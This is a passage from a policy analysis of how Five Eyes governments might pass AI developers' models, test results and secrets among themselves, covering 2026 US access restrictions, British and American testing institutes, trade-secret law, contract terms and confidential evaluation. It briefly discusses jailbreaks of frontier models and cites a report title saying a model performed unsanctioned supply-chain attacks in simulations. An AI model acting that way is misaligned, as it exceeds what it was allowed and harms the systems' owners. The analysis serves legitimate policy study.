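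The AI Security Institute and the NCSC have since written together about using advanced AI to defend networks. They also run a research programme with the science and technology department on keeping AI systems secure, including protecting weights from theft. The department has sought outside contributions through a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*. A developer that answers in detail might end up describing its own defences to GCHQ staff.

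British signals intelligence staff said in April that they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. This is better evidence than a director's former job, which does not prove that GCHQ can read AISI's files, and agencies that defend networks have an obvious interest in AI testing. The Star also reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. A developer that lends AISI a model should therefore expect that GCHQ may use it or see results from it, unless its agreement with AISI prevents this.

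### What the governments share with one another

The published links between these governments vary in what they cover:

| Arrangement | Findings | Methods | Staff | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Possible exchanges | A joint test of a publicly accessible model |
| AISI and CAISI work with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, including to developers | Broad lessons | Not mentioned | Yes, from the developers |
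| UK-Canada partnership, renewed in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Possible exchanges | Not mentioned |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | General warnings | General security advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The British and American governments signed the memorandum in April 2024, when their testing bodies were still called safety institutes. They announced that the institutes would share technical research and information about models' capabilities and risks. The institutes would also explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which neither would need secret access to use.

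The announcement was only a summary, so it doesn't show what either side could do with material a developer supplied in confidence. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with developers, and the new ones might permit more or less sharing.

The work with Anthropic and OpenAI is the clearest public example of AISI and CAISI examining the same developers' systems. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* dates AISI's account of the work to September 2025. Both institutes looked for weaknesses, helped the companies fix them and drew wider lessons about strengthening safeguards. AISI said the companies themselves gave it in-depth access, which suggests that CAISI didn't have to pass the models on.

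AISI called its collaboration with CAISI successful, so the institutes probably compared at least some results. If a tester in London found wording that defeated a safeguard, a colleague in Washington might well have wanted to try it. The companies had invited both institutes to look for such problems, so sharing a finding between them would surprise a developer much less than sending it to a third government the developer had never dealt with.

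Government testers share some methods publicly. AISI publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and several other national institutes use it, including in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A Canadian or Australian tester can therefore copy AISI's approach without seeing any developer's confidential information, but would still need access to a model to test.

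Britain's arrangement with Canada comes closest to connecting civilian AI testing with the intelligence alliance. The two countries renewed their May 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what risks are emerging and how to evaluate them. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations.

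The governments also promised better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The announcement doesn't define "sensitive reporting". It could mean intelligence about a foreign group misusing AI, and it could also include test results on an American developer's model. If AISI found a new jailbreak, it might tell the Canadians that the model had a weakness, explain how it tested for the weakness, or send the exact wording of the jailbreak. Only the exact wording would give them an attack they could use straight away.

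The Cabinet Office does not mention giving Canada access to a model, and a coordinated evaluation wouldn't necessarily require it, because the two institutes could divide the tests and each get access from the developer. The agreement is between Britain and Canada, and its mention of Five Eyes channels doesn't commit Britain to sharing its reports with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, although those channels could make sharing easier.

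In the Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026, CISA and the five agencies' cyber security chiefs warned about frontier models and advised business leaders to install software updates faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for breaches. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement light on details and said it mostly repeated core security advice.

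The signatories called the way they share "cyber threat information" critical to their collective security, referring to established cooperation on attacks and attackers. They did not mention data from AI developers, test results on any particular model or shared access to one. They did not need any of this to write the statement, because developers and AISI had already published enough about new models' hacking abilities to justify the warning.

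The agencies did not have equal access to the models they were warning about. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview while CISA had no access to it, and on the day of the statement a US order still barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Officials with very different access could still agree that companies should patch their software faster, so signing the statement together is not evidence that they had pooled what developers gave them.

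## How the United States treated allied access to AI models in 2026

The US government restricted its allies' access to leading American models twice in 2026. In June it barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. It later reversed both decisions, but Britain's membership of the Five Eyes did not initially exempt it from either. These episodes are the best public test of whether a government's allies also get the access that AI developers give it, although they mostly concern what companies supply openly.

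### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a more powerful model, Mythos 5, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

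The government was worried about a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that the warning about the jailbreak came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

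Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. As the company understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but Britain received no special treatment in return. None of the public accounts mentions an exemption for allied governments, testers or intelligence agencies.

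### How Commerce used export law

Lutnick's directive was an "is-informed letter", which Commerce can use to require one company to get a licence for particular exports without writing a rule for the whole industry. The directive was therefore formally a licensing requirement rather than an absolute ban. Commerce could have licensed exports to AISI or GCHQ the next day, but there is no public sign that it did.

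The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

* The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
* The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

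Neither ground has much to do with Britain or Canada. The directive affected the allies because it applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown considers that scope unprecedented for a rule tied to specific adversaries.

The directive was also the first to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority.

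Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the decision had no interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA may therefore have had no formal chance to argue for its partners, though officials could have consulted it informally.

### The British request for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby the White House over the following weekend to restore British access. Hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost a tool they were using. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban also had direct implications for defence.

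The Next Web reported that Washington had refused Britain an exemption, while City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* described the White House as only "poised" to do so. Both relied on the Telegraph, whose source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. City AM added that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally rather than to Britain alone. Neither article quotes a formal request or a written reply, so it is uncertain whether the White House ever gave a final answer, but Britain did not get an exemption.

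Accounts of the G7 summit that began in France on 15 June also differ. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, representatives discussed over dinner how approved countries or companies might regain access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says that European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump and the heads of AI companies. Both accounts could be true, since the dinner and the meeting appear to have been separate occasions.

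Canada had lost access too. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "Nobody's done anything wrong" but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). In this mild response, he treated the problem as dependence on a supplier rather than a breach of trust between allies.

### How access came back

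Commerce took the first of two steps to relax the controls on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. All of the partners were American, according to Chatham House. A Canadian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government could not.

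On 30 June Commerce removed the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international ones. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* noted that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

### What the security ministers agreed in Sydney

The five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), has a short passage on AI and national security. In it, they committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security.

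This commitment is the nearest thing to a Five Eyes promise on model access, but the ministers did not specify who would get access, to which models or how soon. "Timely" could mean before release or after the Americans have finished their own tests. The commitment also concerns collaboration with companies, so it doesn't oblige any of the five governments to pass a model to another.

The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but they announced no agreed list. If they produce one, the five governments might ask developers for similar information about the same models, which would make the answers easier to compare. Finally, the ministers shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis. A government can describe how its officials coped without revealing anything a developer told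 it in confidence.

Elsewhere in the communiqué, the ministers reaffirmed that lawful access to data is essential for investigating the most serious crimes, and promised to work with industry to preserve it. They did not mention AI developers there, but the principle could apply to chatbot conversations as well as email. This kind of exposure is more familiar to a developer's customers than anything in the passage on AI.

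### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September, less than a week after the Sydney meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners. AISI had not tested it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

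Anthropic gave no public reason. In its launch announcement, quoted by Stan, it said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. The EU's cyber security agency, which is outside the Five Eyes, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month but did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

At first, withholding the model looked like Anthropic's own decision. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* on 9 September that the company had "declined" to submit it. The British government avoided blaming Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*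 (2026) confirms that the institute had early access to that model, with its cyber classifiers turned off.

On 24 September, Politico revealed the White House's request to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, a senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

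The security explanation makes some sense, because if a new model can find flaws that no earlier model could, whoever gets it first can repair their systems first. But British hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay for AISI could leave an ally exposed for longer. The explanation also works only if a British testing body poses some risk to American systems, and the official did not say what that risk was.

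The claim that this was already the policy is hard to check. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra doesn't disprove it, because American officials might have tested that model before the British did. It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an outright order that prompted the decision. None of the accounts gives the date the White House first contacted Anthropic.

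### The October reversal and AISI's access since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary, AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, was more cautious. It said that developers could now share models early without falling foul of the administration, which would leave them free to decline.

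Narayan confirmed the news the next day. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the public confirmation came from the British side.

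AISI has tested a new American model since then. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes attacks on a simulated company network designed with no deliberate way in. The testers had access to versions of OpenAI's models with the cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't get.

However, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the published summary doesn't give the date AISI received it. The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, specified that testing took place before release. The December work is therefore good evidence that AISI has regained privileged access to American models, but it doesn't establish that this access has included any new model before launch. The reports of the reversal also don't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, which had launched almost six weeks earlier.

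### The case that Washington hoards access

One interpretation of these events is that the US government keeps the best models for itself and its own companies. If so, a developer that lends it a model has less reason to worry that it will share the model with the British or Australian government, because a government that won't let an ally have an account is even less likely to give that ally the weights.

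Hoarding would explain why Britain got no exemption in June, why American organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5, and why an official thought it relevant in September that the developers were American. It also fits a broader change in how the United States treats its allies. Axios describes AI models as a new instrument of American influence and says allies count as trusted partners only in some cases. Officials who use access as a bargaining tool would not want the NSA to give it away without getting something in return.

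Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects the restrictions to tighten. He argues that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset and may see early testing abroad as an attempt to govern American technology. The Next Web quotes him as saying that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

The reversals are harder to explain this way. The June controls and the September request each ended within three weeks of becoming public. By December AISI was testing one of OpenAI's strongest public models without its safeguards. American users had faced limits too. In June OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the administration's request. It seems more likely that the government insists on going first than that it has decided to shut its allies out. A delay of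 a few weeks would protect a developer's information only temporarily.

The June directive is weaker evidence of hoarding than it first appears, because Lutnick's legal grounds concerned adversaries and the order applied to allies along with everyone else. The reported refusal to exempt Britain is stronger evidence, because by then officials had to consider a particular ally and its reasons for wanting access.

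### What the public disputes can't show about secret sharing

The year's events may also reveal very little about the intelligence agencies. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and the National Cyber Director's office approached OpenAI and Anthropic. As far as the public accounts show, neither told the NSA what it could give GCHQ. If an NSA analyst used Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a widely used email server, the agency could still send GCHQ a report on the flaw under its ordinary release rules, and British staff would benefit from the model without using it.

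This would help explain why cooperation between the agencies seemed undisturbed. They issued their joint statement on frontier models during the June ban. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judged that trust between European and American cyber specialists stayed strong through the episode because of years of joint operations and intelligence sharing. Commerce officials can cut off a British bank's account without the NSA changing what it shares with GCHQ.

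These events don't rule out secret sharing, but they aren't evidence of it either, because the same headlines would have appeared whether the NSA was passing on everything it learned from Mythos or nothing.

British signals intelligence staff said they got access to Mythos Preview through AISI. This is slight evidence against a routine secret supply of models, because they would have had less need to go through AISI if the NSA regularly shared its own access with GCHQ. Downing Street's lobbying in June is weaker evidence, because British hospitals and businesses had also lost Fable 5, and no intelligence channel could have restored it to them.

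The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because hoarding concerns the model, while secret sharing may concern only what an agency learns by using it. The public evidence favours the view that the United States restricts access to running models and decides when allies receive it. The events of 2026 provide little evidence about whether it shares test results and software flaws. A government might even have more reason to share findings while it withholds the model, since warning an ally about a specific flaw helps the ally without giving up the advantage of exclusive access.

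### Evidence that would separate the two

The most revealing fact would be what GCHQ could use in September, while AISI was without Mythos 5.1. The institute's exclusion closed Britain's known route to Anthropic's newest model. If GCHQ staff were using it anyway, somebody else had supplied it, and the NSA would be an obvious candidate. Other records could help too:

| Record | What would suggest hoarding | What would suggest sharing between agencies |
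|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's use of Mythos 5.1 in September | No use while AISI was excluded | Use through an NSA account or copy |
| NSA reports produced with the help of Mythos | Mostly marked NOFORN | Mostly cleared for the other four countries |
| Commerce's licence files from June | Refusals to allied agencies | Licences for allied agencies |
| The unpublished White House testing framework | A ban on giving foreign governments access or results | Permission to give them either |

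These records could also show that allies receive the NSA's findings but cannot use the models, if NSA reports are cleared for all five countries while foreign access to the models is banned.

Most of this is unlikely to become public soon. The lawsuit over the June directive might reveal Lutnick's letter and some of the reasoning behind it, but the case concerns Commerce's powers rather than the NSA's exchanges. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ whether it had Mythos 5.1 in September, but if the model came from the NSA, originator control might prevent the committee from publishing the answer.

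## Legal, contractual and technical limits a developer can rely on

A developer can most reliably keep its model weights from an allied government by never giving its own government a copy. Legal protection is weaker because American and British law, while restricting what officials may do with a company's secrets, both allow disclosures that officials have legal authority to make, which may include sharing with allies. A contract can add some of the missing protection if the developer negotiates it before handing anything over.

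### The US Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers a firm's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" when an official learns of them on the job. Model weights and unpublished training methods would almost certainly qualify. The Act has no exception for friendly governments, so a CAISI tester who emailed a developer's training methods to GCHQ without legal authority could be committing a crime.

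However, the ban applies only to disclosures "not authorized by law". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure if an agency issued it properly under a power granted by Congress. An informal understanding between the NSA and GCHQ would not meet that test. American officials would probably point to the National Security Act, under which the Director of National Intelligence oversees relationships with foreign intelligence services. It is uncertain whether such a general power authorises disclosing a company's trade secrets.

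A prosecution would be unlikely in any case. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government must prove the employee knew that official policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. An analyst who followed agency policy on releases to the Five Eyes would have a good defence.

The company can't sue under the Act itself, as the court also held in *Chrysler*. It can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, to ask a judge to block an unlawful disclosure, but only if it learns of the plan in time. After a disclosure, it might seek compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay a company whose trade secrets it reveals after promising to keep them confidential. A written promise from CAISI could therefore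 support a claim for compensation, although a developer might struggle to prove its loss if the secret had gone to one allied agency rather than to competitors.

### Cooperative research agreements

The statutory wording is firmer for companies that work with a federal laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which both sides contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a project. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, no trade secrets or confidential commercial information that the government obtains from its partner "shall be disclosed". Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, this ban has no exception for disclosures that another law authorises.

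The law's wording suggests that its ban covers sharing with foreign governments, though it doesn't mention them. A separate provision, on licences for inventions, forbids the government only to "publicly disclose" a company's secrets. Congress left "publicly" out of the general ban, which implies that a private transfer to an ally would also break it. However, the law preserves agencies' "existing authorities", so an intelligence agency could argue that it keeps its power to share with allies. NIST, CAISI's civilian parent, would find that argument harder to make.

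Results the partners produce together have less protection. The laboratory "may" protect them for up to five years, or up to 30 if the agency decides they need longer to reach the market. A CAISI report on how well a model writes attack code could therefore be easier to share than the secrets the developer supplied for the test.

It is unclear which testing deals qualify. MeriTalk described the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding. The law defines a CRADA by what the parties do rather than by its title, so a memorandum might count, but a developer would be safer with an agreement that cites the law. Procurement contracts don't count, so a company that only sells the NSA access to a model can't rely on this protection. The ban also has no remedy of its own, so a developer could bring only the same lawsuits as under the Trade Secrets Act.

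### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that give the government technical details of attacks and weaknesses. Under a stopgap funding package, it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The law has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

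Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay in renewing them to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the Act lapses again, it will still protect what companies shared while it was in force, but not what they share afterwards.

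The Act covers security vulnerabilities, including software flaws that a model has found, and methods of defeating a security control, which arguably include jailbreaks. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, a company that reports such a vulnerability or method keeps its trade-secret protection and can designate the report as its proprietary information. Agencies must withhold the report from public-records requests and may use it only for listed purposes, such as cyber security, preventing serious harm and prosecuting espionage.

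These rules restrict federal agencies and don't mention foreign governments. They also spread information quickly inside the US government, because the Department of Homeland Security must automatically pass reports to a group of other departments, including Defense, which contains the NSA. The president cannot choose the NSA to run a second intake system, but the agency can still receive reports that arrive through Homeland Security's.

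Allies can receive some of this material too. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* describes a service, built to carry out the Act, through which participants, including foreign governments, exchange threat data in real time. An allied agency may therefore see a flaw that a developer reports through the service, unless the developer restricts further sharing. The Act requires sanctions for officials who knowingly misuse the material, but it doesn't give the developer a right to sue them.

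### Confidence and disclosure in British law

In Britain the main protection is the judge-made duty of confidence. Under *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), a company generally has to show that the information was confidential, that the recipient knew or should have known to keep it confidential, and that the recipient used or disclosed it without permission. The duty applies wherever the information goes, so if AISI gave CAISI a British developer's unpublished methods without consent, the developer could claim damages unless the public interest justified the disclosure. A court can't issue an injunction against the government in an ordinary civil claim, but it can declare that the disclosure would be unlawful.

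Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for the purposes of the agency's functions without breaching a duty of confidence or any other restriction, "however imposed". GCHQ may likewise disclose information it has obtained when this serves the proper discharge of its functions, and the section doesn't limit the recipients to British bodies.

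AISI could therefore give a developer's secrets to GCHQ, and GCHQ could give them to the NSA, without either breaching confidence. The words "however imposed" appear to cover contracts too. If so, a promise by AISI not to tell GCHQ might be unenforceable, even if AISI had signed it in good faith. The promise could still influence officials' behaviour, since AISI depends on developers' goodwill.

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 requires GCHQ's director to ensure that the agency discloses information only as far as necessary for its functions or for criminal proceedings. Limits in data protection and interception law also apply. But GCHQ makes the initial judgment about what is necessary, and one of its functions is to serve national security, which officials could easily connect to helping the NSA.

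A company that suspects misuse can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can award compensation and order a British agency to destroy records it holds, but can't order the NSA to destroy a copy. The company would also need a reason to suspect a transfer, and no general rule requires GCHQ to tell it about one.

### Contract terms that would matter

A contract can deal with allied sharing directly. These five terms would help most:

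| Term | What it should settle | Closest published precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients | Which bodies may see the material, including other agencies of the same government | CISA's terms for exchanging threat data |
| Consent before onward sharing | Written approval from the developer for each new recipient | The 1961 US-UK General Security Agreement, though only a government can consent |
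| Notice of any transfer | A warning early enough for the developer to object or go to court | None close |
| Separate rules for findings and access | Whether permission to share a result also covers accounts, prompts or weights | The 2024 US-UK memorandum, which limited the planned joint test to a publicly accessible model |
| Deletion dates | When the tester and every later recipient must erase their copies | The NSA's memorandum with Israel, with a one-year limit on some files |

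None of the precedents is an agreement between a leading developer and a government tester. NIST refused to release its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Those memoranda, or the versions CAISI has since renegotiated, may contain all, some or none of the five terms. Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements but leaves their content to the unpublished White House framework.

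NIST has published the terms of a smaller programme. Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a company gives NIST access to a chatbot for research measurements, which NIST will not use for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". A similar limit in a CAISI agreement could stop officials from using a model lent for testing to do intelligence work.

CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing Terms of Use* (2022) contains the most detailed public rules on passing company information to other organisations. The supplier attaches a handling level that controls further sharing. CISA removes the supplier's identity unless the supplier agrees to reveal it. Recipients outside the federal government may use the information only for cyber security, but federal agencies may use it for any purpose listed in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If CISA asks, a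 recipient must describe in writing how it enforces the handling level.

Federal agencies join under a separate agreement, but every other participant, foreign or domestic, has to accept CISA's terms, so the terms would bind an allied agency that received a report through the service. An ordinary contract between a developer and CAISI binds only the two of them. To bind AISI as well, the developer would have to require CAISI to get a signed promise from AISI before sending it anything. CISA's terms are less useful after a transfer. They set no deletion date and don't require CISA to tell the supplier who received its report, and the main sanction is removal from the service.

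The rule separating findings from access needs particular care because governments have good reasons to exchange findings. A developer might let CAISI tell AISI that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but require new consent before CAISI shares the prompts that made it do so, and separate permission before a British tester gets an account. Without these distinctions, a clause allowing CAISI to share "evaluation information" could cover almost everything except the weights.

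If the US government breaks a binding contract, the usual remedy is money from the Court of Federal Claims rather than an order to retrieve the information. A memorandum of understanding may not be binding. Even with a strong contract, the developer might be unable to prove a secret transfer, because the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

### Testing without handing over the weights

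When a government tests a model on the developer's own servers, it sends prompts and receives answers but never holds the weights, so officials have no copy to give an ally, even if the law would allow it. The developer can also watch for unusual use, limit the number of queries and close the account when the test ends.

The disadvantage for the government is that the developer may see the prompts. A question about how to attack a particular foreign network could reveal a secret operation, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge could be dangerous to disclose. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for a copy of the model they can run on a classified system.

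Confidential evaluation is meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data that its owners keep private. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will research ways to test AI systems while keeping the model, data or test questions confidential. The announcement gives intellectual property and national security as possible reasons for secrecy. It reports no results and doesn't commit CAISI to using these methods when it tests developers' unreleased models.

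A pilot that Google DeepMind announced five months later shows how such a test can work. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a test of a Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part, but CAISI did not. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains the main steps:

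1. Google and the evaluator each submit their confidential code and material.
2. They approve what will run.
3. The enclave runs the evaluator's prompts through the model.
4. The evaluator can't see the weights, and Google can't see the prompts or the responses.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, so it is only a first step towards testing the most powerful models. It was still a clear advance on a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic and AISI tried OpenMined's software with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology data, so neither organisation had real secrets at stake.

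Confidential evaluation prevents the developer from seeing what the tester is doing. In an ordinary test, the developer might see in its logs that a government analyst was searching for flaws in a foreign electricity company's software, or collecting enough answers to train an imitation of the model. In a double-blind test, the developer would have to prevent this beforehand, by refusing to approve the code or capping the number of responses. Google ran the pilot on its own cloud. If a developer instead put its weights in an enclave on a government's computers, it would be relying on the hardware to keep out an owner with the skills of the NSA.

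No form of testing stops an evaluator from sharing the results, because the evaluator has to learn something for the test to be useful. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results, according to Anthropic's account, quoted by MeriTalk. Anthropic's launch announcement named the recipient as the American institute that later became CAISI. AISI could share those results without giving the Americans the model. Testers can also pass on techniques they remember, including a jailbreak that works on other companies' models.

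### Covert collection and legal orders

All these protections depend on the developer having chosen to give its government something. An agency that intercepts the developer's emails or breaks into its network hasn't signed a contract. If the agency belongs to an ally, the US Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply to its staff either, and state immunity would usually block a lawsuit against the ally's government. American laws against stealing trade secrets offer little protection against the developer's own government, since they exempt its otherwise lawful activities.

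A developer also can't use a contract to refuse a valid legal order. If the US government serves a Section 702 directive for a foreign customer's messages, the company has to comply or challenge the directive in the surveillance court, whatever it has promised the customer. Testing on its own servers doesn't protect the messages from such an order, because the messages are on those servers. Deleting prompts sooner leaves the developer with less to hand over, and better security makes covert collection harder, but neither gives the developer control over what an agency shares once it has the data.

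## What each additional partner adds to the risk

Each allied government that receives a developer's information adds two risks. It might lose the information to a spy, a leaker or a hacker, or it might use it for something the developer never agreed to, such as helping a competitor. The risk of loss is well documented, because people in one member state have exposed secrets shared by the others at least three times since 2007. The evidence on misuse is mostly about allies' motives.

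### Three leaks of shared secrets

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold intelligence to Russia for about four and a half years. He worked at a naval intelligence centre in Halifax and had access to information shared by all five countries, according to The Moscow Times. CTV News reported that he walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered his services. He then searched for files containing the word "Russia", took them home on floppy discs and memory sticks, and copied them into an email account that his Russian contact could also open. Russia paid him about $3,000 a month.

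Police arrested Delisle in January 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had endangered agents and exposed intelligence-gathering methods. His lawyer called the harm "theoretical", because nobody knew exactly which secrets he had passed on. A Canadian intelligence official told the court that allies might stop sharing some of their material with Canada. Delisle's search method limited the damage, since a report on an AI developer would probably have reached Moscow only if it mentioned Russia.

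Edward Snowden took far more, removing more than 1.5 million documents from NSA networks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his mass downloading to 12 July 2012, about ten months before he flew to Hong Kong. He used common download tools and login details that he got from colleagues. One co-worker asked why he was using so much storage, but Snowden had an explanation. The volume didn't set off any alerts because his job involved moving large numbers of files.

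Some of the documents Snowden took were British. In August 2013 police at Heathrow stopped David Miranda, whose husband was reporting on the leak, and took a hard drive from him. According to the High Court of Justice's *Miranda v SofS Home Dept* (2014), a senior British security official said the drive held about 58,000 highly classified UK intelligence documents. ITV's *The damage of Edward Snowden's revelations* (2013) reported that this was only part of what Snowden had. GCHQ had therefore lost many secrets through a contractor in Hawaii whom it had never employed.

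The official said that releasing the documents would probably cause very great damage and might lead to deaths. Sir David Omand, the former GCHQ director, assumed that Russia and China had analysed the leaked data, according to IBTimes UK's *Snowden Leaks 'Most Catastrophic Loss in British Intelligence History'*. Snowden denies giving anyone all the documents. The House committee, which was very hostile to him, conceded that the full damage was unknown and complained that the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small fraction of the documents.

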